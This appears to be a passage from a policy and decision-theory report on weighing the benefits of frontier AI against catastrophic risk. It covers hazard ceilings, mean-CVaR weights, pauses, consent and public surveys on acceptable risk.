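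Without safety research, the final model's state hazard alone would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times. In the central case, a company that puts all its computing power into safety needs 2.9 months for each halving, or 17.2 months in total. It has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay. But if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as in the central case, 30 months is too short and no policy can fulfill both promises.

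Gan suggests that the company first spend 12 months putting all its computing power into safety research and building no stronger models. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow the full-speed path a year late with an eighth of its capacity instead of half. The rest still goes to safety research, and customers get nothing until the path is complete. The company keeps both promises under this policy if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as in the central case. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the central case, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

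A regulator with better evidence about safety research could protect people just as well while giving up less. The table compares versions of the policy, with productivity measured relative to the central case.

| Policy | Lowest productivity at which it keeps the ceiling | Chance of catastrophe in the central case | Five-year services lost | Two-year services lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | above 1.00 | 75% | 0% | 0% |
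| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare capacity into safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% | 100% |
| Learn for 12 months, then put the usual 5% into safety | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% | 51% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40% into safety | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% | 52% |

All these figures depend on the scenario. One group of forecasters puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%. Both are far below the 75% that Gan uses. Gan also assumes that companies obey the rule, that assessors can measure the hazard and that the danger ends when the final stage arrives.

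Gan reports risk and service value separately and sets no exchange rate between them. The exchange rate hardly matters when the risk is 75%. Suppose, for illustration, that losing 13% of services lowers the value of success in the running example by 13%, from +50 to +43.5. Full speed then has an expected value of −62.5, and the slower path has +32.0. The slower path would still have the higher expected value if success were worth ten times as much.

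When the risk is lower, the exchange rate can determine which policy is better. Gan scales the ceiling down with the risk, so if full speed carried a 5% chance of catastrophe, the same policy would cut it to about 0.3% with the same loss of services. If a success is worth +50, the slower path has a slightly higher expected value, +43.1 against +42.5. If a success is worth +500, full speed is better, at +470 against +433. A regulator who ignores benefits can therefore choose well when the risk is very large but make a serious mistake when it is small.

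A tail-only rule based on CVaR at 5% would give no reason to slow down in the original scenario, because it scores risks of 8% and 75% the same, at −100. A ceiling on hazard at least distinguishes between the two risks.

But a monthly ceiling limits the total risk only loosely. If the three companies together stayed at Gan's combined ceiling of 4.9% a month for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would reach 77%, slightly more than at full speed. The simulated risk is much lower because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of the period. Three companies that each stayed at the AI Futures Project's example cap of 1% a month for 18 months would together create a risk of about 42%. Capping the total risk over the whole period, an option Gan also mentions, would limit the chance of catastrophe more directly.

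Regulators could instead control how companies use their computing power, which is easier to observe than hazard. The AI Futures Project suggests that at least 70% go to customers and 25% to published safety research. Unlike a ceiling, rules of this kind fix the dates of development and let the risk vary. If safety research achieved nothing, minimum shares that delayed development by the full year permitted would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company would spend longer with each dangerous model. Under a ceiling, less productive safety research would lengthen the delay instead, from 12 months to 25 if the research were half as productive as in the central case.

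### Risk without consent

AI can endanger people who don't profit from it. Touzet and colleagues define AI risk by its harms, rather than follow a broader international standard that also counts unexpected benefits as risk. They do so partly because that standard mainly concerns risks to an organisation, while AI puts society at large at risk. A company may offset its own losses against its own gains, but it is much less clear that it may do the same with other people's deaths.

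An average can hide the fact that some people bear the risk without sharing the benefits. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that the path with a 2% chance of catastrophe brings +500 to the tenth of the population that controls the technology and nothing to anyone else. Success is still worth +50 on average, and the average expected value is still +47. But nine people in ten face a 2% chance of −100 with nothing in return, so their expected value is −2.

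One answer is to share the gains. If success brought each of these people slightly more than 2 units, they would gain on average, and the owners would give up less than 4% of their gains. People who judged their own prospects by CVaR at 5% would want at least 67 units each. Only 50 are available per person, so no division could satisfy everyone if all of them were that cautious.

The comparison with banks is also limited because, unlike a bank's creditors, the people AI puts at risk may share in its benefits. For example, someone whom AI might kill may have a cancer that it could cure. A rule that ignores the cure to protect her leaves out part of what she has at stake.

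A patient who dies during a pause in AI development never agreed to the pause, either. Defenders of the pause can reply that withholding a benefit is less serious than imposing a danger, and most people probably accept some version of that distinction. But drivers impose small risks on strangers every day without asking them. The lack of consent therefore seems to justify limiting the risk a company may impose to well below what the company would choose for itself, but not to zero.

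Going above that limit would require the public's agreement. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI has said that whether and how to proceed with fully autonomous AI self-improvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices" about the benefits and risks. Touzet and colleagues also leave how much risk to tolerate to democratic deliberation. Voters can't make an informed choice under a rule that forbids them to consider the benefits.

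### Whether the benefits can wait

Society can usually still get the benefits of AI after a pause, unless the pause becomes permanent, but nobody can reverse extinction. OpenAI's framework tracks only abilities that could cause harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy. The Irish Times column argues for precaution on the same grounds. A survivable disaster might lead to stricter rules, as Thalidomide did for medicines in Britain, but after a true catastrophe it would be too late to learn anything.

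The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman are among those who, as Gan notes, study how a society should adopt a technology while it is still learning about the harms. A small illustrative example shows what learning is worth. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI is completely safe and a 20% chance that it is dangerous, in which case developing it causes a catastrophe half the time. The overall risk is 10%, and developing now has an expected value of +35. Waiting reveals which case holds but lowers the value of success to +45. If AI turns out to be dangerous, developing it would be worth −27.5, so society declines. The expected value of waiting is

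0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 0 = +36

Waiting has a slightly higher expected value and removes the risk of catastrophe. But if waiting lowered the value of success by more than 6.25 units, developing now would have the higher expected value. The total size of the benefit also matters. If success is worth +500 now and +450 later, developing now is worth +440 and waiting is worth +395, because society would go ahead even after bad news.

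Irreversibility can be a good reason to wait, but how good depends partly on the size of the benefits. If the benefits counted for nothing, there would never be a reason to stop waiting. People who maximise expected value don't need to put extra weight on the tail to account for irreversibility, as long as they treat waiting as an option.

Waiting can also be dangerous. During a pause in Gan's scenario, the latest model stays in use and its state hazard continues. A month's pause at the start, when the model is fairly safe, reduces the total danger. With the usual amount of safety research, a pause that begins after about 16 months increases the total danger, because the model in use is by then very dangerous and little of the path remains for new knowledge to make safer.

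Gan's results also bear on Bostrom's advice to develop quickly and pause late. In Gan's central case, a 12-month pause works best at the very beginning, when it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. The best start moves to the tenth month only if stronger models make safety research up to three times as productive and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless later. Even then, pausing at the best time leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for pausing at once. These results depend on Gan's assumptions about how danger grows, but they show that research gains must be large to make up for the danger that comes before a late pause.

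### Estimates from interested parties

The Irish Times column gives reasons to suspect AI developers' motives even when they call for caution. They may want relief from an expensive race, a comfortable cartel with friendly regulators, or a way to head off outside rules. Their claims about AI's benefits to the world deserve at least as much suspicion, because exaggerating those benefits helps them sell the product.

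Company rules correct for this only slightly. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Risk Reports include the company's reasoning for continuing development. Anthropic's own experts draft these reports. An outside review is required only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. A company with money at stake can therefore often decide alone whether its benefits justify its risks.

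Setting every benefit to zero still leaves the measure open to false claims, because the company that claims the benefits usually also supplies much of the evidence about danger. In the running example, the path with a 2% risk has a CVaR of −10. Doubling the claimed success from +50 to +100 raises it to +20, and so does halving the claimed risk from 2% to 1%. Under a harm-only tail measure, a false claim about benefits has no effect, but halving the claimed risk still improves the result from −40 to −20, so a developer who wants approval would concentrate on the risk estimate.

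The claims about harm are speculative too, as the gap between 5% and 75% shows. An outsider might reasonably cut a company's estimate of the benefits by nine tenths, but leaving the benefits out amounts to estimating them at zero, which is unlikely to be right. With success reduced to +5 and a 1% chance of catastrophe, the running example still has an expected value of about +4. Discounting the benefits makes the test harder to pass, but they still affect the result.

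Outside reviewers who meet Anthropic's existing independence rules could examine claims about benefits, such as medical progress, as well as claims about safeguards, although they would need different expertise. The rules forbid the reviewing organisation from having a financial interest in the company. The people who conduct the review, and everyone above them in their organisation, may not have such an interest or a close personal relationship with anyone at Anthropic.

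### Leaving the benefits to developers

Companies need little encouragement to pursue the benefits of AI, so a safety rule may need to address only the harm. Mengesha argues that companies profit from speed and market share, while society depends on resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks. A company that slows down or maintains emergency capacity pays the full cost, but everyone shares the protection. In Gan's scenario, a company at full speed devotes 95% of its computing power to customers and capability research and 5% to safety. A regulator who gave the benefits more weight would reinforce an already strong market incentive.

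The argument works for a rule that limits risk and lets companies do as they choose below the limit. A company that seeks the greatest benefit within such a limit acts much like a decision-maker who maximises the mean subject to a floor on the tail. But if no project can meet the limit, companies can't produce the benefits, however much they want to. Revenue is also an imperfect guide to the benefits that matter most. In Jones's models, longer lives justify far more risk than faster growth does, but a company may earn more from office software than from medicine for people who can't pay.

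A limit on probability alone can also overlook measures that would make a catastrophe less severe. Mengesha objects that company policies focus on prevention and include little about how to respond when it fails. Mengesha proposes a public register where AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file plans for specified emergencies. If such preparation halved the damage in the running example, from −100 to −50, CVaR at a 2% risk would rise from −10 to +10, but a cap on the probability of catastrophe would not reflect the improvement.

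Choosing the limit also requires an estimate of how much benefit it would sacrifice. In the example of a project that society could run at any scale, tightening the floor on CVaR from −36 to −9 nearly halved the expected value. A regulator who never looked at the benefits couldn't know whether the extra protection would reduce them slightly or severely.

Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that each combines firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for others. For AI, they suggest that developers model the risks, independent experts audit those risk models, and regulators compare the results with thresholds fixed in advance. Firm guarantees will be hard to give, because developers train AI systems instead of designing them part by part, and can't fully explain how they work.

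In such a system, the experts who estimate the chance of disaster should ignore the benefits, since a cure for cancer doesn't make a model less likely to escape human control. The regulator who applies the threshold can ignore them too, which makes it easier to resist a company that promises large benefits. But the legislators who set the threshold have to consider them, because the public would give up far more under a cap of 1% a month if AI were about to end most diseases than if it were about to improve advertising.

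## Setting the weight between benefits and the tail

A legislature that weighs the benefits of AI against its risks has to decide how much benefit to give up to improve the worst outcomes. The weight λ expresses that decision in the mean-CVaR objective, (1 − λ) × expected value + λ × CVaR. Because λ describes a preference, no experiment can show that one value is correct. But analysts can work out which values would change a decision and compare them with the risks that people accept elsewhere.

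### An exchange rate between mean and tail

The weight λ makes one unit of CVaR worth λ / (1 − λ) units of expected value, but this exchange rate means nothing without a tail level. At λ = 0.9, the path with a 2% chance of catastrophe scores −4.3 with a tail of 5% and +22.7 with a tail of 10%, so the same weight leads to refusal in one case and acceptance in the other. (All figures from the running example are illustrative arithmetic.)

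The value scale matters too. If catastrophe were worth −1,000 instead of −100, the largest weight at which the 2% path passes would fall from 0.825 to 0.073. Two people who both set λ at 0.5 may therefore disagree about whether that path passes, because they value catastrophe differently.

### Break-even weights

Finding the λ at which the verdict changes is often easier than specifying λ directly. Suppose developing AI now carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, and waiting cuts this to 2% but lowers the value of success from +50 to +30. This is a much larger loss than in the earlier example, where delay left the value of success at +45.

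| | Expected value | CVaR at 5% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | +35 | −100 | 35 − 135λ |
| Later | +27.4 | −22 | 27.4 − 49.4λ |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Developing AI later instead of now lowers expected value by 7.6 units and raises CVaR by 78, a loss of about 0.10 units of expected value for each unit of CVaR gained. Never developing it lowers expected value by another 27.4 units and raises CVaR by the last 22, a loss of about 1.25 for each unit gained. Developing now is therefore best when λ is below 0.089, developing later is best between 0.089 and 0.555, and never developing is best above 0.555. People with weights of 0.1 and 0.5 would both choose to develop later, despite their very different attitudes to risk.

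The boundaries depend heavily on how much safety the delay buys:

| Chance of catastrophe after waiting | Now is best | Later is best | Never is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | λ below 0.057 | λ above 0.057 | at no weight |
| 2% | λ below 0.089 | λ from 0.089 to 0.555 | λ above 0.555 |
| 3% | λ below 0.146 | λ from 0.146 to 0.352 | λ above 0.352 |
| 4% | λ below 0.259 | at no weight | λ above 0.259 |

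At λ = 0.4, for instance, society should wait if waiting lowers the risk to 2%, but should never develop AI if waiting lowers it only to 3%. At that weight, a better estimate of what safety research can achieve would help more than further argument about λ. Widening the tail from 5% to 10% has a similar effect, because Later then has a CVaR of +4 and never developing AI isn't the best choice at any weight.

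Burgh and Melo give real examples of both situations. They study a planner who allocates college places or job training and puts extra weight on the people who end up worst off, so their tail consists of people rather than possible futures. The extra weight substantially changes who should get a place in data on college attendance, but provably leaves the allocation unchanged in data from a job-training experiment. There is no need to argue about a weight before finding out whether it changes the decision.

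### Working back from an accepted risk

Few people have an opinion about λ, but many can say how much risk they would accept. In the original example, with catastrophe at −100 and success at +50, a path passes if the effective probability of catastrophe, w(p), is at most one third. Setting p to the highest probability someone would accept and solving w(p) = 1/3 for λ gives the weight.

| Highest chance of catastrophe accepted | Implied λ | Units of mean per unit of CVaR |
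|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.167 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.259 | 0.35 |
| 5% | 0.298 | 0.43 |
| 3% | 0.532 | 1.14 |
| 2% | 0.825 | 4.70 |
| 1% | none | none |

λ is much more sensitive to the limit when the limit is low. Moving the limit from 10% to 5% changes λ by only 0.04, while moving it from 3% to 2% changes λ by 0.29. In the choice between now, later and never, a person with a limit of 3% waits, while a person with a limit of 2% gives up AI permanently. Hardly anyone can tell a 2% risk from a 3% risk, so an exact λ derived from a low limit deserves little trust. But people with a wide range of limits should choose to wait, from about 2.9% to 27% in the original example.

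A limit of 1% fits no λ at all, because even the tail-only rule accepts risks of up to 1.67%. Someone who sincerely holds that limit must disagree with another part of the model:

- They may think that catastrophe is worse. If it were worth −500, a 1% limit would imply a λ of 0.43.
- They may care about a narrower tail. At a tail level of 1%, the same limit implies a λ of 0.33.
- They may reject the form, for instance because they think that nobody has the right to impose such a risk.

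The first possibility is a problem even for limits that do fit. A 2% limit implies a λ of 0.825 if catastrophe is twice as bad as success is good, but a λ of 0 if catastrophe is 49 times as bad. So we can't tell from one answer whether someone fears the tail or believes that extinction is a very great loss. In theory, we could find out by asking what limit they would set if success were ten times as valuable. The person with the high λ would raise the limit to 5%, and the person with the high estimate of the loss would raise it to 17%.

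### Past choices about dangerous technology

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer how much risk society accepts from the risks it had already accepted. He compared the death rates of activities and technologies with their monetary benefits. People seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they chose as from dangers others imposed on them, and the accepted risk seemed to rise roughly with the cube of the benefit.

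Neither pattern fits a mean-CVaR objective. Under the cubic rule, doubling the benefit makes eight times the risk acceptable, but below the tail level the mean-CVaR cutoff can at most double. If someone would choose to take a 2% risk, Starr's factor of 1,000 would put their limit for an imposed risk at 0.002%, and no λ on the example's scale gives that limit. A single weight leaves out whether people chose the danger, which Starr's figures suggest matters a great deal to them.

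Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues questioned the method in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The ratings showed little systematic relation between current risk and benefit, and participants generally considered the current risks too high. The level of risk they said would be acceptable, however, did rise with the benefit. Current risk levels may simply reflect what companies sold, what regulators managed to enforce and how little people knew, so they are poor evidence of what people wanted. AI lacks even this kind of evidence, since no public has ever knowingly accepted a stated chance of extinction in return for a new technology.

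### Prices hidden in existing limits

A regulator's decisions also imply a range for λ. In the running example, cutting the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1% raises the mean by 1.5 units and CVaR by 30. If the measure that does this also lowers every outcome by 6 units, a regulator who requires it must have a λ of at least 0.158. If the same regulator declines an equally effective measure that lowers every outcome by 12 units, their λ is at most 0.368. A record of such decisions would narrow the range further. Requiring a measure that lowers every outcome by less than 1.5 units sets no lower bound on λ, because expected value alone justifies it.

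The method assumes that regulators know the costs and act consistently, which they don't. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (1995), Tammy Tengs and colleagues found that some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion for each year of life saved. This range is too wide for a single weight to explain.

Limits on large accidents look more relevant, because they concern deaths that happen together. A Dutch guideline for hazardous sites lowers the tolerable yearly frequency of an accident with the square of the number of deaths, so an accident that kills 100 people must be 100 times rarer than one that kills ten. This does add extra caution about shared disasters, but the caution depends on the number of deaths, not on whether an outcome is among the worst 5%, so it belongs in the value scale and gives no value for λ. The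 rule also doesn't extend to extinction, because for eight billion deaths it would allow a frequency of about one in 10²³ a year, which no policy could meet.

Few existing limits are specific to AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that most AI risk management standards predate today's general-purpose systems and cover narrow ones.

The values that governments put on saving lives have a different weakness. A figure such as the $10 million that US agencies use comes from small, separate risks of death. If people maximised a mean-CVaR objective in their own lives, a small risk of death would lie entirely inside their personal 5% tail, and they would give it 1 + 19λ times its weight in a simple expected value, or 6.7 times at λ = 0.3. The $10 million could therefore already include a tail weight, and a model that added λ would count that weight twice.

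A large willingness to pay for safety also doesn't prove that λ is high. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a planner who puts no weight on the tail would still give up a substantial share of consumption to remove even a long-run extinction risk that seems almost negligible, especially if the planner is patient and AI makes the economy grow fast.

### What surveys ask

In a survey of 933 Australians, half of the respondents wouldn't accept even a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. This is the closest thing to a direct question about the trade-off, but *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) summarises the survey without giving the wording of the questions.

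These terms are close to those in the running example. If people have 40 years left on average, they lose 40 years in a catastrophe and gain 20 from success, so the loss is twice the gain, even before counting the climate. Half of the respondents are therefore stricter than even the tail-only rule. At a tail level of 5%, a mean-CVaR maximiser who refuses a 1% risk must think catastrophe more than four times as bad as the success on offer is good, and more than 99 times as bad at λ = 0.

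But they may have had different reasons. Some may have been thinking of later generations. Others may have doubted that anyone would deliver the 20 years, or objected to a company putting them at risk. "Catastrophic" also needn't mean extinction. And some people presumably say no to any stated chance of disaster, however small. These reasons matter for policy, but a λ fitted to the answers would mix them together.

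In the same survey, 80% of respondents would support a ten-year delay that cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%. The tail weight this implies depends on how much of the benefit they thought they would lose by waiting. With success at +50, even someone with no tail weight, who maximises expected value, would support the delay if it reduced the benefit by less than about 14%. If respondents expected to lose half of the benefit, their support would imply a λ of at least 0.14.

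Noetel puts more emphasis on another result, that 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is one in 30 million per flight. Airlines have achieved that level of safety, but people would still fly if the risk were higher. If the same figure were the limit on the risk of an AI catastrophe, then even under a tail-only rule, catastrophe would have to be about 1.5 million times as bad as success is good. Few people who hope AI will cure their diseases seem likely to believe that.

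Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) similarly points out that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. That is true enough for a plane, because the passenger can stay at home, but a patient who will otherwise die within months may well take a drug with a 10% chance of killing her. Axios also observes that inside an AI lab a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If so, an expert and a voter who both say 10% aren't accepting or refusing the same thing.

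Other recent surveys ask for ratings or verdicts, which can't be turned into an exchange rate. Lowy Institute's *Majority say risks outweigh benefits* reports that 64% of Australians think AI's risks outweigh its benefits, up 12 points from 2024, but a person with any λ could reach that view by expecting enough harm. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, asked 2,000 American adults to rate reasons for and against building superhuman AI. Of those surveyed, 67% called solving all major scientific challenges a good reason to build it, and 66% called possible human extinction a good reason not to. These similar percentages don't show that Americans consider the two equally important, because people can call both reasons good and still think one of them decisive.

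Ratings of specific outcomes show that benefits influence people's judgement even when the subject is frightening. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 1,100 participants rated statements about AI in ten years' time on scales from negative to positive. They considered it riskier for AI to escape human control than for AI to decide about our death (57% against 51%). But they felt worse about AI deciding about our death (−51% against −46%), probably because they saw even less benefit in it (−43% against −24%). The statements gave no probabilities, so we can't tell from the ratings how much benefit would make up for a given risk.

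People also may not act on the probabilities they report. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discusses a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Some of the 27% may think that nothing can be done, and others may have meant much less by "likely" than a forecaster would. In six studies with 2,541 people in the United States and China, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024), in *How important is the end of humanity?*, found that participants considered preventing extinction a global priority but didn't put it above every other social issue. This finding counts against treating λ = 1 as the public's view, but it is consistent with nearly every other value.

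None of these surveys supports a particular λ. A better survey would describe the catastrophe and the alternative to AI, say who would get the benefits, and ask for the highest acceptable risk at several sizes of benefit. It would also need to ask separately what respondents believe about the risk. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) did part of this by having experts and American voters rate the likelihood and impact of 18 dangers, but those ratings did not cover benefits.

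### Choosing with a range of weights

If the evidence only narrows λ to a range, a decision-maker can still rule out any option that another option beats at every weight in the range. With a range of 0.1 to 0.5, this rules out both alternatives to waiting.

When the range is wider, the decision-maker needs a further rule. Benjamin Armbruster and Erick Delage developed a general approach in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete* (2015). They start from what is known about a person's preferences, such as an aversion to risk and some choices between gambles, and consider every utility function that fits. They then judge each option by the utility function least favourable to it and pick the option that does best.

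That approach is less helpful for choosing λ than it sounds. CVaR is never higher than the mean, so the least favourable weight is always the largest in the range, and whoever argues for the largest plausible weight decides the outcome. If λ could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, for example, the method is equivalent to using 0.9, and society never develops AI.

Regret gives a more balanced rule. At each weight in the range, the decision-maker works out how far each option's score falls below the best available score. They then pick the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the example, the largest shortfalls are 86.5 for developing now, 22.5 for never developing and 17.1 for developing later, so they would wait. A drawback of this rule is that adding an option to the list can change how the others rank.

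### Who may set the weight

AI developers know their systems best, but they have the weakest claim to choose λ. They receive an unusually large share of the gains, so the same chance of catastrophe looks more acceptable to them even if their attitude to risk is ordinary. The public seems to agree that developers shouldn't decide alone. According to Noetel, only 23% of Australians trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters in the United States, 62% preferred government-led safety standards and 24% preferred company-led ones.

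Experts are well placed to estimate the probability of catastrophe, but they have no special claim to decide how much benefit should outweigh it, because knowing how a model works doesn't tell them what a human future is worth. They also value outcomes differently from the people they would be choosing for. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares how 119 AI experts and 1,100 members of the public rate possible developments, and finds that the two groups differ in how valuable they think these are.

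Many people would nonetheless leave the decision to scientists. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents most often chose international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with technology companies fourth. But how to develop AI is partly a technical question, and respondents who wanted scientists to answer it may not have wanted them to choose the weight as well.

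The remaining candidates to set λ are the people exposed to the risk, who in this case are everyone. They can't each choose their own λ, because there will be only one policy. A legislature can choose for them, and voters can remove it if they dislike the result. But it answers to only one country, and a catastrophe would reach others, so the legislature would also be choosing for foreigners who had no vote. An international agreement would be fairer to them, but it would include governments that don't answer to their own citizens.

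A vote wouldn't require people to agree on λ. Suppose that 30% of voters have weights below 0.089, 40% have weights between 0.089 and 0.555, and 30% have weights above 0.555. Waiting then beats developing now by 70% to 30%, and beats never developing AI by the same margin. If voters agree on the facts, the option preferred by the voter with the median weight wins every vote between two options, because a voter's preference between any two options switches only once as λ rises. Real voters also disagree about the facts, so a middle option may not win.

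The AI Policy Institute's results show the same pattern. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. Nobody can calculate a λ from these choices because the voters heard no probabilities, but the pattern suggests that a legislature could find a policy with majority support without asking anyone for a number.

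### A published weight or a published frontier

Governments could publish one λ, with its tail level and value scale, and apply it to every decision about AI. US agencies already treat the value of a life roughly this way, using similar figures for rules about cars, chemicals and workplaces. A published weight makes decisions easier to predict and check, and makes it harder to reach a verdict first and choose the weight afterwards. This is a strong argument for a published weight when a single developer or regulator faces many similar decisions, such as which safeguards to require for each new model.

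The argument is weaker for the few decisions that matter most. As the restricted programme showed, when the options are few and indivisible, there can be reasonable compromises that no value of λ selects. A published number also gives false authority to the judgements behind it. An official who wants a project to go ahead could leave λ alone and raise the claimed value of success, which is much harder for outsiders to notice.

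The alternative is to publish the efficient frontier, meaning every option that no other option beats on both mean and tail, and let elected politicians choose. The method of Salo and colleagues suits this because it lists these options and lets earlier decisions change the probabilities of later events. That matters for AI, where a safety programme is worth having because it changes the chance of catastrophe. Legislators would see how much mean benefit they would give up for each step towards safety, and nobody would have to assign the public a specific λ, such as 0.4.

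But whoever draws up the list of options has a great deal of influence. The AI Policy Institute found that 57% of voters would ban local data centres when the alternative was to allow them with no AI rules, and 38% when the alternative included safeguards. The ban was worded identically both times. An official who wants a particular policy could leave a good alternative off the list, so outsiders should be able to add options. Politicians may also choose inconsistently from one year to the next, giving up a lot for a small gain in safety and then refusing a gain that would require giving up little.

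Publishing the break-even weights next to the frontier would help with this. If a legislature chooses to wait in the example, its choice implies a λ between 0.089 and 0.555. Suppose officials later propose a measure that would cut the remaining risk from 2% to 1%. To be consistent with its earlier choice, the legislature should adopt the measure if it lowers the value of every outcome by less than about 3.5 units and reject it if the reduction is more than 15. Between those figures, its earlier choice doesn't settle the question, and the members would have to debate it again.
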